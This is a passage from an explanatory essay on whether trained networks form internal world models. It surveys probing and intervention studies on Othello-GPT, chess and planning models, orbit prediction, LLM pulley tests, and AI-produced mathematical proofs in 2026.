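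This check does not rule out that the network computes something simpler than the board and the probe works out the board from that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the original result, and later work suggests it was partly justified. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report that Othello-GPT labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Linear probes using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.5% of the time in the later layers, against about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

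A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let the owner of a disc be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let the turn be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it cannot multiply the owner by the turn. A nonlinear probe can, and that is probably the step it was adding. The 75% is roughly what a linear probe would score by finding the empty squares, which are a little under half of the board on average, and guessing the colour of the rest.

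The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the network's task better than the researchers' labels did, because the network has to predict moves for both players. If every disc changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's, so with "mine" and "yours" the same calculation works for both. A failed probe may therefore only mean that researchers looked for the wrong quantity. Successful probes can miss things too. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which a separate probe for each square ignores.

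### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its record of the board by editing that record. They took a partly played game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other colour. The list of moves stayed the same. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding to the activations a fixed vector that represented "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square.

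| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, in positions that can arise in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, in positions that cannot arise in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Under this scoring, each illegal move the network includes means it missed a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means the network predicted exactly the legal moves on at least 94% of the edited boards. The second row is the most convincing because no game in the training data could have reached those positions, so the network cannot have memorized what usually follows them.

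When the researchers changed the board in only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original, because it could still use unedited information about earlier moves. They therefore had to repeat the edit in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, although one layer may be enough to read the state. In their later paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues compare the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from.

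The network can also find legal moves without the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this happened more often as the game went on. By then there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. The probes also become less accurate near the end. Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and a shortcut, much as Claude did to get from Dallas to Austin.

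The quality of the record also depends on the training games. Li and colleagues trained another network on games from Othello championships, in which people were trying to win. Its top move was illegal about 5% of the time, and even nonlinear probes got at least 9% of squares wrong. The Manhattan networks showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the random data was also far more plentiful, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of data.

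### Many small rules for one board

Othello-GPT has to work out each board position from the whole list of moves so far at once. It cannot update the board after each move, as a person following the game does, because that would require a layer for every move, and it has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Finding the empty squares is easy, since a square stays filled once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer gathers this information, after which a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones 98.9% of the time. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because a disc may have flipped several times and each flip depends on who owned the discs around it.

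In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that the network handles this with many rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. If the last move was on A4, at the edge of the board, and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are both filled, a neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because the disc on A4 must have trapped something and may well have done so along that line. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4. If both were "mine" and D4 was empty, the move trapped nothing there, and other neurons have to outweigh the mistake. Lin and colleagues thought the network computes the board entirely from such rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact method.

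Singh and colleagues searched automatically for rule-like neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Most of these rules use the state of the board instead of computing it. For example, a neuron may be active when a square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the empty square legal.

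The researchers then tested whether these neurons do what the rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when the other pattern did. Outside the sixteen central squares, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern and 0.8% of positions with the other. So the rules are fairly specific, but in most positions something else also supported the move. Singh and colleagues mention other mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not work like rules.

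They also checked for a second copy of the board. After the fifth layer, they removed the directions in the activations that their probes relied on and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. Whatever combination of mechanisms computes the board, the model has a single record of it at that point, at least as far as linear probes can detect. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) also reads the board after the fifth layer, because probes are accurate there.

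When Llama 3 does subtraction, each rule adds directly to the scores of possible answers. Othello-GPT instead uses one set of rules to add to a record of the squares and another set to find the legal moves from that record, so editing a single disc in the record changes every move that depends on it.

The network's rules are still much less compact than the game's own. A programmer would write the test for a legal move once and apply it to every square in every direction. The network uses separate neurons for different places, so it can have a good rule for one corner of the board and a poor one for another. Even after training on 20 million games, it occasionally makes an illegal move.

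### Seven language models on the same game

Othello-GPT had never been trained on ordinary text. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights. After training on the full set of about 24 million random games, all seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

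The researchers ran each kind of model both with weights learned from text and with fresh weights. Earlier training on text did not help overall, and it often made results worse when there were fewer games to learn from. After 200,000 games, BART's error rate was 14% with fresh weights and 24% with weights learned from text.

Yuan and Søgaard compared language models with each other instead of using probes, which they thought could give misleading results. They took two models' activations for the same games, found the rotation that best aligned them, and measured how similar the aligned activations were. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier experiments.

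This seems too generous. The language models in the comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and with that few random games they still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. High similarity between two models therefore can't mean that both represented the board accurately. They might also look alike because both record simpler things, such as the last move and how far the game has gone. And without interventions, the comparison cannot show that a shared representation affects the moves. The study's more useful result is that language models of very different designs and sizes can learn to play legally from lists of moves.

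### Two sets of rules in one network

A language model that explains pulleys needs more than one set of rules, because the force is different when each pulley has its own rope. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied how one network stores conflicting rules. They trained networks the size of Othello-GPT on 40 million games, half of them ordinary Othello and half one of three variants. In the first variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped row flip. In the second, trapped discs come off the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

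The networks learned both games almost perfectly and used a shared representation of the board for both. Editing the board in one game with a probe trained on the other worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. With scrambled names, the directions that represented the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions.

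Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and the first variant but lead to different boards, so the network has to estimate which game it is in. Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers, which responds mainly to squares where the two games would differ. To test the circuit, they took the total probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games and measured the share that went to moves from ordinary Othello. This share was 0.48. Adjusting the circuit in one direction raised it to 0.68, and in the other direction lowered it to 0.01. Adjusting a similar attention unit outside the circuit made no difference.

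When the researchers disabled the circuit, the network still gave 96% of its probability to legal moves. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary accuracy score would barely show the damage, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

The network handled the second variant differently. Random games of that variant almost never look like ordinary Othello for long, so after an opening that is legal in both games, the network mostly stopped representing the variant's board. Probes for that board were then right only 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary board.

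This result shows that the state and the choice of rules can be partly separate inside a network, so one can be right when the other is wrong. This kind of rule change would not distinguish the two tic-tac-toe programs, because the network learned each set of rules from 20 million games and did not have to adapt to a new one. The researchers caution that they tested only small networks, each trained on an equal mixture of two games.

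### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

Chess networks show more clearly how much an accuracy score can hide. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks of 86 million weights each on lists of chess moves. Some learned from random games and others from games between people or chess programs. On new games of the kind they had trained on, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

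Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it never chooses an illegal move after a legal sequence. To look for failures, they wrote a program that plays White against the network. On each turn, the program picks the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each game started from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training games.

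None of the networks was sound. The program forced an illegal move in at least 97% of contests against every network trained on random games. One of the most resistant networks, trained on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess, made an illegal move in just under 40% of contests. When the contests began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network had looked sound because it tends to pick moves that people would choose, which keeps the game in positions like those in its training data. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game was longer than any in their training data, although the rules of chess do not depend on the length of the game.

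The researchers then tested whether a faulty record of the board caused these failures. They trained linear probes to read the position, and wrote a second program that chose moves to make the probe as wrong as possible. This program was much less successful than the first. Against one network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 97% for the first program. Even when it forced an illegal move, the probe's board was rarely the reason. Among the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of these moves would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the board encoded in the activations, but the network chose it anyway. Training networks to output the board as well as predict moves made almost no difference to how sound they were.

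Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their chess networks. That seems to contradict the Othello results, but they did not edit the represented board to see whether the moves changed. They also probed only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. In Othello-GPT, nonlinear probes were already less accurate in the last layer than in the one before it. The chess networks could still be using a board in their middle layers. The experiments do show that a network can have a nearly perfect record on ordinary games and still make illegal moves in a great many legal positions.

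### Planners that represent which actions are allowed

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a similar comparison on Gemma 2, a general language model from Google with 9 billion weights. Emami, Qiang and Graf trained it further on written plans for Blocksworld block-stacking problems and for a simple problem about delivering packages by plane. Some versions learned from efficient plans made by planning software, and others from random legal actions, with or without steps that returned to an earlier arrangement. The basic versions reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the same size.

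The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added every possible next action, legal or not. They then checked whether a linear probe could separate legal actions from illegal ones, and whether the language model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one.

| Training plans | Probe separates legal from illegal actions | Plans where all legal actions rank above all illegal ones |
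|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Almost perfectly | 81% |
| Random actions without returning to an earlier arrangement | Almost perfectly | 29% |
| Efficient plans | Almost perfectly | 9% |

Some versions appear to represent which actions are legal without using the information, but some of the gap has a more ordinary explanation. A language model trained on efficient plans should give a high probability to the next step of an efficient plan and almost none to any other action, legal or not, so its probabilities should not be read as a list of legal actions. Also, the probe read the activations after the action was in the text. It may therefore detect that a written action breaks the rules, which doesn't show that the model had that information when choosing what to write.

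The results on larger problems are harder to dismiss. The language models were trained on problems with three to five blocks and tested on problems with six to ten. The probes still separated legal from illegal actions well, but the plans got much worse. The version trained on efficient plans reached the goal 59% of the time with six blocks and 6% with ten. The version trained on plain random actions had the best probabilities on the original problems but never reached the goal on the larger ones, perhaps partly because its training plans had at most five steps.

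The record of the state was also patchy. Probes could detect whether the robot arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so it remains unclear whether the language model uses its record of legal actions or whether that record is inert, like the word grids.

### From board games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT represents the state of the board without having been given it and uses that state to choose its moves, but it computes the state at least partly from many local rules. Finding narrow rules in a language model therefore doesn't show that it lacks an internal state, because the rules may produce that state. Nor can we conclude that a model used a general method just because it has a state that controls its output. For example, even if editing a language model's internal state changes its answer about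 which drink a character believes is in a cup, the model may have worked out the original belief from rules that fail in unusual stories.

Other features of the Othello case may not carry over to ordinary text. The list of moves fixes the board completely, and every game follows the same few rules. The training data contained about a billion moves, all from Othello. Ordinary text describes its subjects less completely, and a language model has to store what it learns about pulleys in the same weights as everything else. The Othello case therefore shows that next-word prediction can produce a state that the network uses, but not how often this happens for subjects people ask chatbots to explain.

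Such a state is also much harder to test for in a language model. Kenneth Li notes in The Gradient that the Othello board contains everything needed to predict the next move, whereas researchers know at best a small part of the corresponding state for a real language model. They can list every legal move in Othello, but they cannot list every correct continuation of an explanation. They may also look for the wrong quantity, as they did with black and white. For example, a researcher might look for the number of ropes holding up a load when the model represents the share of the weight on each rope.

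Thousands of ordinary games did not reveal how easily the chess networks could be led into illegal moves. This suggests that if a language model computes its states from many local rules, asking it more questions of the usual kind would not reveal where it fails.

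## Whether knowledge carries over to new problems

Ordinary games did not expose the chess networks' weaknesses, because in ordinary positions both a large set of rules and a good internal model usually produce legal moves. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking a different kind of question about the same subject. A person with a good mental model of a hoist can use it to work out the force, the length of rope to pull and the direction each pulley turns, while someone who has memorised only the forces must learn the other answers separately. Transfer, the use of knowledge from one task in another, is therefore the sharpest test that researchers can run without access to a model's activations, and they can also use it on commercial language models.

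The usual example comes from astronomy. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted where the planets would appear, but they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity accounts for the same ellipses. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that people could also apply Newton's law to the path of a cannonball, the Moon's pull on the tides and the launch of a satellite.

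### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newtonian mechanics. Three of the four researchers had worked on the Manhattan study. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either once a week or once every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed at its last known position.

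Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used masses and distances to predict orbits should need only a few examples to start reporting forces. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

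They repeated the test with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Then they used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
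| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The network probably doesn't compute anything like them, since symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds even when the numbers follow no law.

To check that the task was possible, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had been given, and the software recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, which had only the orbits and two true forces that the researchers supplied for each test system. A light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the network had to infer the mass from those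 forces. The test on our own solar system avoids this problem because the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one.

### Two measures of what a network assumes

Vafa and colleagues also devised the inductive bias probe, a general test of a network's inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it has few examples. A handful of examples can't settle what to predict in a new case, so every learner has to make assumptions, and its predictions reveal which cases it treats as alike. Unlike other probes, this one doesn't read the network's activations.

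In Othello, different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move lists, and had it predict labels for others. They did this 100 times with new random labels. A board outside the examples has no correct label, so they could not measure accuracy. They measured two probabilities instead:

Same state, same prediction: P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

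Different state, different prediction: P(m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here x and x′ are two lists of moves, φ(x) is the board that x leads to, and m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. Both measures matter, because a network that always predicts 1 scores perfectly on the first but fails the second. The researchers rescaled them so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board.

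The study compared five network designs, each before and after training on 20 million Othello games. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read a sequence one item at a time, and the two Mamba designs are their modern relatives.

| Network | Same state, fresh weights | Same state, trained | Different state, fresh weights | Different state, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
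| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

After training, every network's top move was legal more than 99% of the time. Yet training on the games did not improve the transformer's score on the first measure, and it lowered its score on the second. Part of the reason is that the networks tended to group boards by the moves they allow. The trained transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but the legal moves right.

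These scores look worse than they are, because a player who knows the board perfectly might still give two boards that differ by one disc the same label, and would then score lower on the second measure. A network may also record the latest move alongside the board, and fine-tuning on arbitrary labels can make it rely on either. The same paper reports that training did carry over to more natural questions about the board. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, against 75% for one with fresh weights. It correctly identified whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half 97% of the time, against 86%.

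The low scores are consistent with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves, because a network can use a board to choose moves without relying on it when learning something else.

### How the encoding had broken up space

The orbit result drew wide attention. *Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that if a model predicted orbits accurately without Newton's laws, this would be powerful evidence against the idea that today's AI can understand the world. But *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the way the network received its coordinates.

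Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. Each token starts with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read positions from the learned vectors and got an R² of about 0.86. The vectors captured roughly where each bin lay but not the finer details, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

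A network that can't tell distances precisely can't compute a force that depends on the square of the distance. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might have held a better map in a form that a linear probe misses. Such a map would help explain how the network predicted orbits so well.

One remedy is to use fewer bins. In a simpler experiment, with points swinging back and forth along a line, the quality of the map followed the rule

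1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Another remedy is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. In long predictions, planets often fell into their sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every amount of data they tried.

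The network still had not learned Newton's law. When it had access to the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues then limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

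A little physics explains why two positions make the difference. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. The acceleration aₜ is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and use it to predict the planet's path. With only two positions, it can't easily fit the curve, but the formula gives it a simple way to use the force.

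### What each side can take from the orbits

The critics' central point still holds after the reply, because near-perfect predictions did not guarantee a general law even when Liu and colleagues had repaired the encoding. The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because ellipses are less sensitive to noise. In this case, the better predictor had the less general internal model, which is a problem for Sutskever's claim that predicting well enough means understanding what produced the data. Liu and colleagues also chose a window of two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

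Defenders can reply that an ellipse is a real internal model, far more compact than a list of positions, and that the failure came from the network's training rather than from a limit of transformers. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a network recovers hidden variables when doing so helps with many different tasks, and this network had only one task. Its training didn't include cannonballs or tides, so learning a law that also covers them would not have helped it, whereas a language model trains on text about orbits, cannonballs and tides.

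Liu and colleagues' reply also has gaps. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the network never had to infer it. They also relied on linear probes, which can find a force in the activations without showing that the network could apply it to a new task. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether their network could do that.

### Giving language models the same problem

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for all the outcomes. They did not tell the models that the outcome was the strength of the gravitational force.

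Anyone who guesses the rule needs only one known outcome to calculate the others. In the paper's printed example, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The square of its distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. This product stays the same throughout the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 0.0000323.

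Most of the language models' predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to those predictions were simpler than the orbit network's, but no more physically correct. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they had apparently failed to recognise that it applied. But the sample was only five solar systems, and the models had to write out 450 numbers each time. Guessing values between the known ones takes far less work than doing 450 calculations. These were the leading language models of early 2025, and a current one that could run code might handle the task quite differently.

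### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on the pulley problems that psychologists use with people. None of these is a reasoning model, so the results are out of date. The method is still useful because it distinguishes using a rule of thumb from having a model of the mechanism.

The language models received drawings of pulley systems as TikZ code, which lists the position of every rope and pulley. They had to estimate the mechanical advantage, which is the load divided by the pull needed to lift it. Robertson and Wolff drew ten basic systems with advantages from 1 to 5. They added pulleys that only redirect the rope and leave the advantage unchanged, so that counting pulleys would give wrong answers. They also varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness, and scattered unconnected parts around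 the drawing, for a total of 810 drawings.

The four versions tested got the exact answer between 23% and 26% of the time, compared with 20% for randomly guessing a number from 1 to 5. Their estimates rose with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o, and irrelevant details such as the ceiling height had little effect. But the best predictor of an estimate was the number of pulleys. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for this and other features of the drawing, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose reliably with the true advantage.

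In a second experiment, each working system appeared beside a jumble of the same parts, and the language models had to choose which had the greater advantage. They were right 81% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of correct cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. The models' explanations were worse than their choices. GPT-4 once said it picked the working system because it had "more pulleys", although both drawings had three.

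The third experiment replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were all connected but passed no force to the load. Accuracy fell to 51%. The F1 scores were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o's accuracy of 55% was slightly above chance, but it did not consistently get the same pairs right when the two drawings swapped sides. The earlier success therefore probably came from noticing disorder rather than following the rope.

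The wording of the third experiment was flawed, though. Its first question, like the second experiment's, was which system had the greater mechanical advantage, but its final question was which would "move the block with LESS force". A language model that took this to mean less force on the block would have had good reason to choose the broken system.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these studies on current reasoning models. The closest newer test, *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026), has 1,120 questions about 18 mechanisms, with correct answers generated by a simulator. The questions are more about causes and directions of change than exact numbers. Some descriptions allow more than one outcome, and a correct answer must include them all. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, correctly answered 76% of the least complex questions and 38% of the most complex.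 People would also do worse on complicated mechanisms, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 lacked an internal model of them. But it does show that a fluent explanation of a simple mechanism is weak evidence that a language model will answer questions about a complicated one correctly.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models had to turn descriptions of mechanical systems into simulations. The models generally chose the right approach and concepts, but often got individual quantities wrong. A learner who asked about a hoist might get the right principle but the wrong number of ropes.

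### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that knowledge does carry over comes from mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems in the last few months.

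Gowers had argued that language models can do more than find counterexamples, which a system can sometimes reach by trying enough cases. OpenAI's October release supports this. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of these results are counterexamples. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

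Some of the proofs transfer methods between very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

Other proofs avoid an obstacle that had stopped mathematicians. One is about whether any procedure can always tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof does not need such a formula.

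Much of this is still recombination, as Kambhampati would expect. Before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version of it, and that paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Sauer describes mathematicians as having only a few tricks, which they skilfully apply again and again. If a person who reuses a method in a distant field shows understanding, we can't deny that a language model does too just because the method is familiar.

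Some results also came partly from people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It left out one solution after an author wrote that it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

### Whether a proof requires an internal model

A system without any internal model could in principle find a proof by generating sequences of steps until a checker accepts one, but there would be far too many sequences to try. If a proof has 100 steps and each has ten plausible options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A 50-page paper takes perhaps 50,000 tokens to write, so this is enough for between 20 and 400 drafts. The language model must therefore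 have had very good guidance about which steps would help.

That guidance has to reflect something about the structure of the problem. It could come from a general representation of the objects involved, or from a huge stock of rules about which methods suit which kinds of statement. Readers can't tell which from a proof alone, just as they couldn't from a list of legal Othello moves. OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed record of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the proofs themselves.

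Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. A mathematical object's definition determines all its properties, whereas a description of a real hoist leaves out most of what is true of it. Messages could give Bender and Koller's octopus a complete definition of a prime number, even though they could not teach it what a coconut was. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that a language model can represent and use abstract structure, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for things that text describes incompletely.

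### What written working and proof checkers add

Writing out its work lets a language model carry out more steps than fit in its layers, because it can return to a result many thousands of tokens later. Part of any model it has of a problem may therefore be in the text, as with the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing unfamiliar games. Mathematicians also keep part of a problem on the blackboard. Writing helps only if the language model can read its notes correctly and tell which line to write next, so the answer still depends on what happens in the activations.

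About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof checker. A theorem that Lean has checked is true regardless of what the language model understood. OpenAI withdrew three other proofs within days and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics.

Lean can't confirm that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant. For the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a person can compare it with the original. A longer translation could contain an error that Lean wouldn't detect, and in October nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

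Even without Lean, mathematicians can sometimes check an answer quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that on a Sunday afternoon in July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. An explanation of why pulleys work can't be checked this way, so anyone relying on it depends much more on whatever produced it.

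### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in September 2026 that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields. They are mainly concerned about human understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. A company that uses solved problems to measure its models can produce answers much faster than people can absorb the ideas behind them.

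The same reasoning applies to language models. When only people produced solutions, a solution was good evidence of understanding, and so was a clear explanation. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

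*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) offers a more practical standard. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them all. By that standard, OpenAI's system shows some understanding. Four other papers in the October release cite the system's weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof about equations in fractions depends on two other new results from the release.

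Using an idea is different from coming up with a new way of seeing a subject. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that a system can reason productively with a model it has acquired and still lack a particular way to obtain a new one. For example, Kepler's data were available to everyone, but it was Newton who described them in terms of forces. A good test would be to change a definition in a solved problem and ask the language model which steps of the proof still hold and what new idea could repair the rest.

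In the year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-5.5 still got most questions about the more complicated mechanisms wrong. People tend to infer one ability of a language model from another, and they may infer even more from news of the proof. Someone learning about pulleys could therefore expect too much of a model's answers.

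## Whether explaining and doing draw on the same knowledge

People who learn from a language model usually read its explanation first, then rely on the model for other tasks, such as checking an exercise or working out a new case. That is safe only if a good explanation is a sign that the model's other answers will be right too. A good explanation may not be such a sign if the model learned to explain from textbook prose and to calculate from worked problems.

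### Why exams work on people

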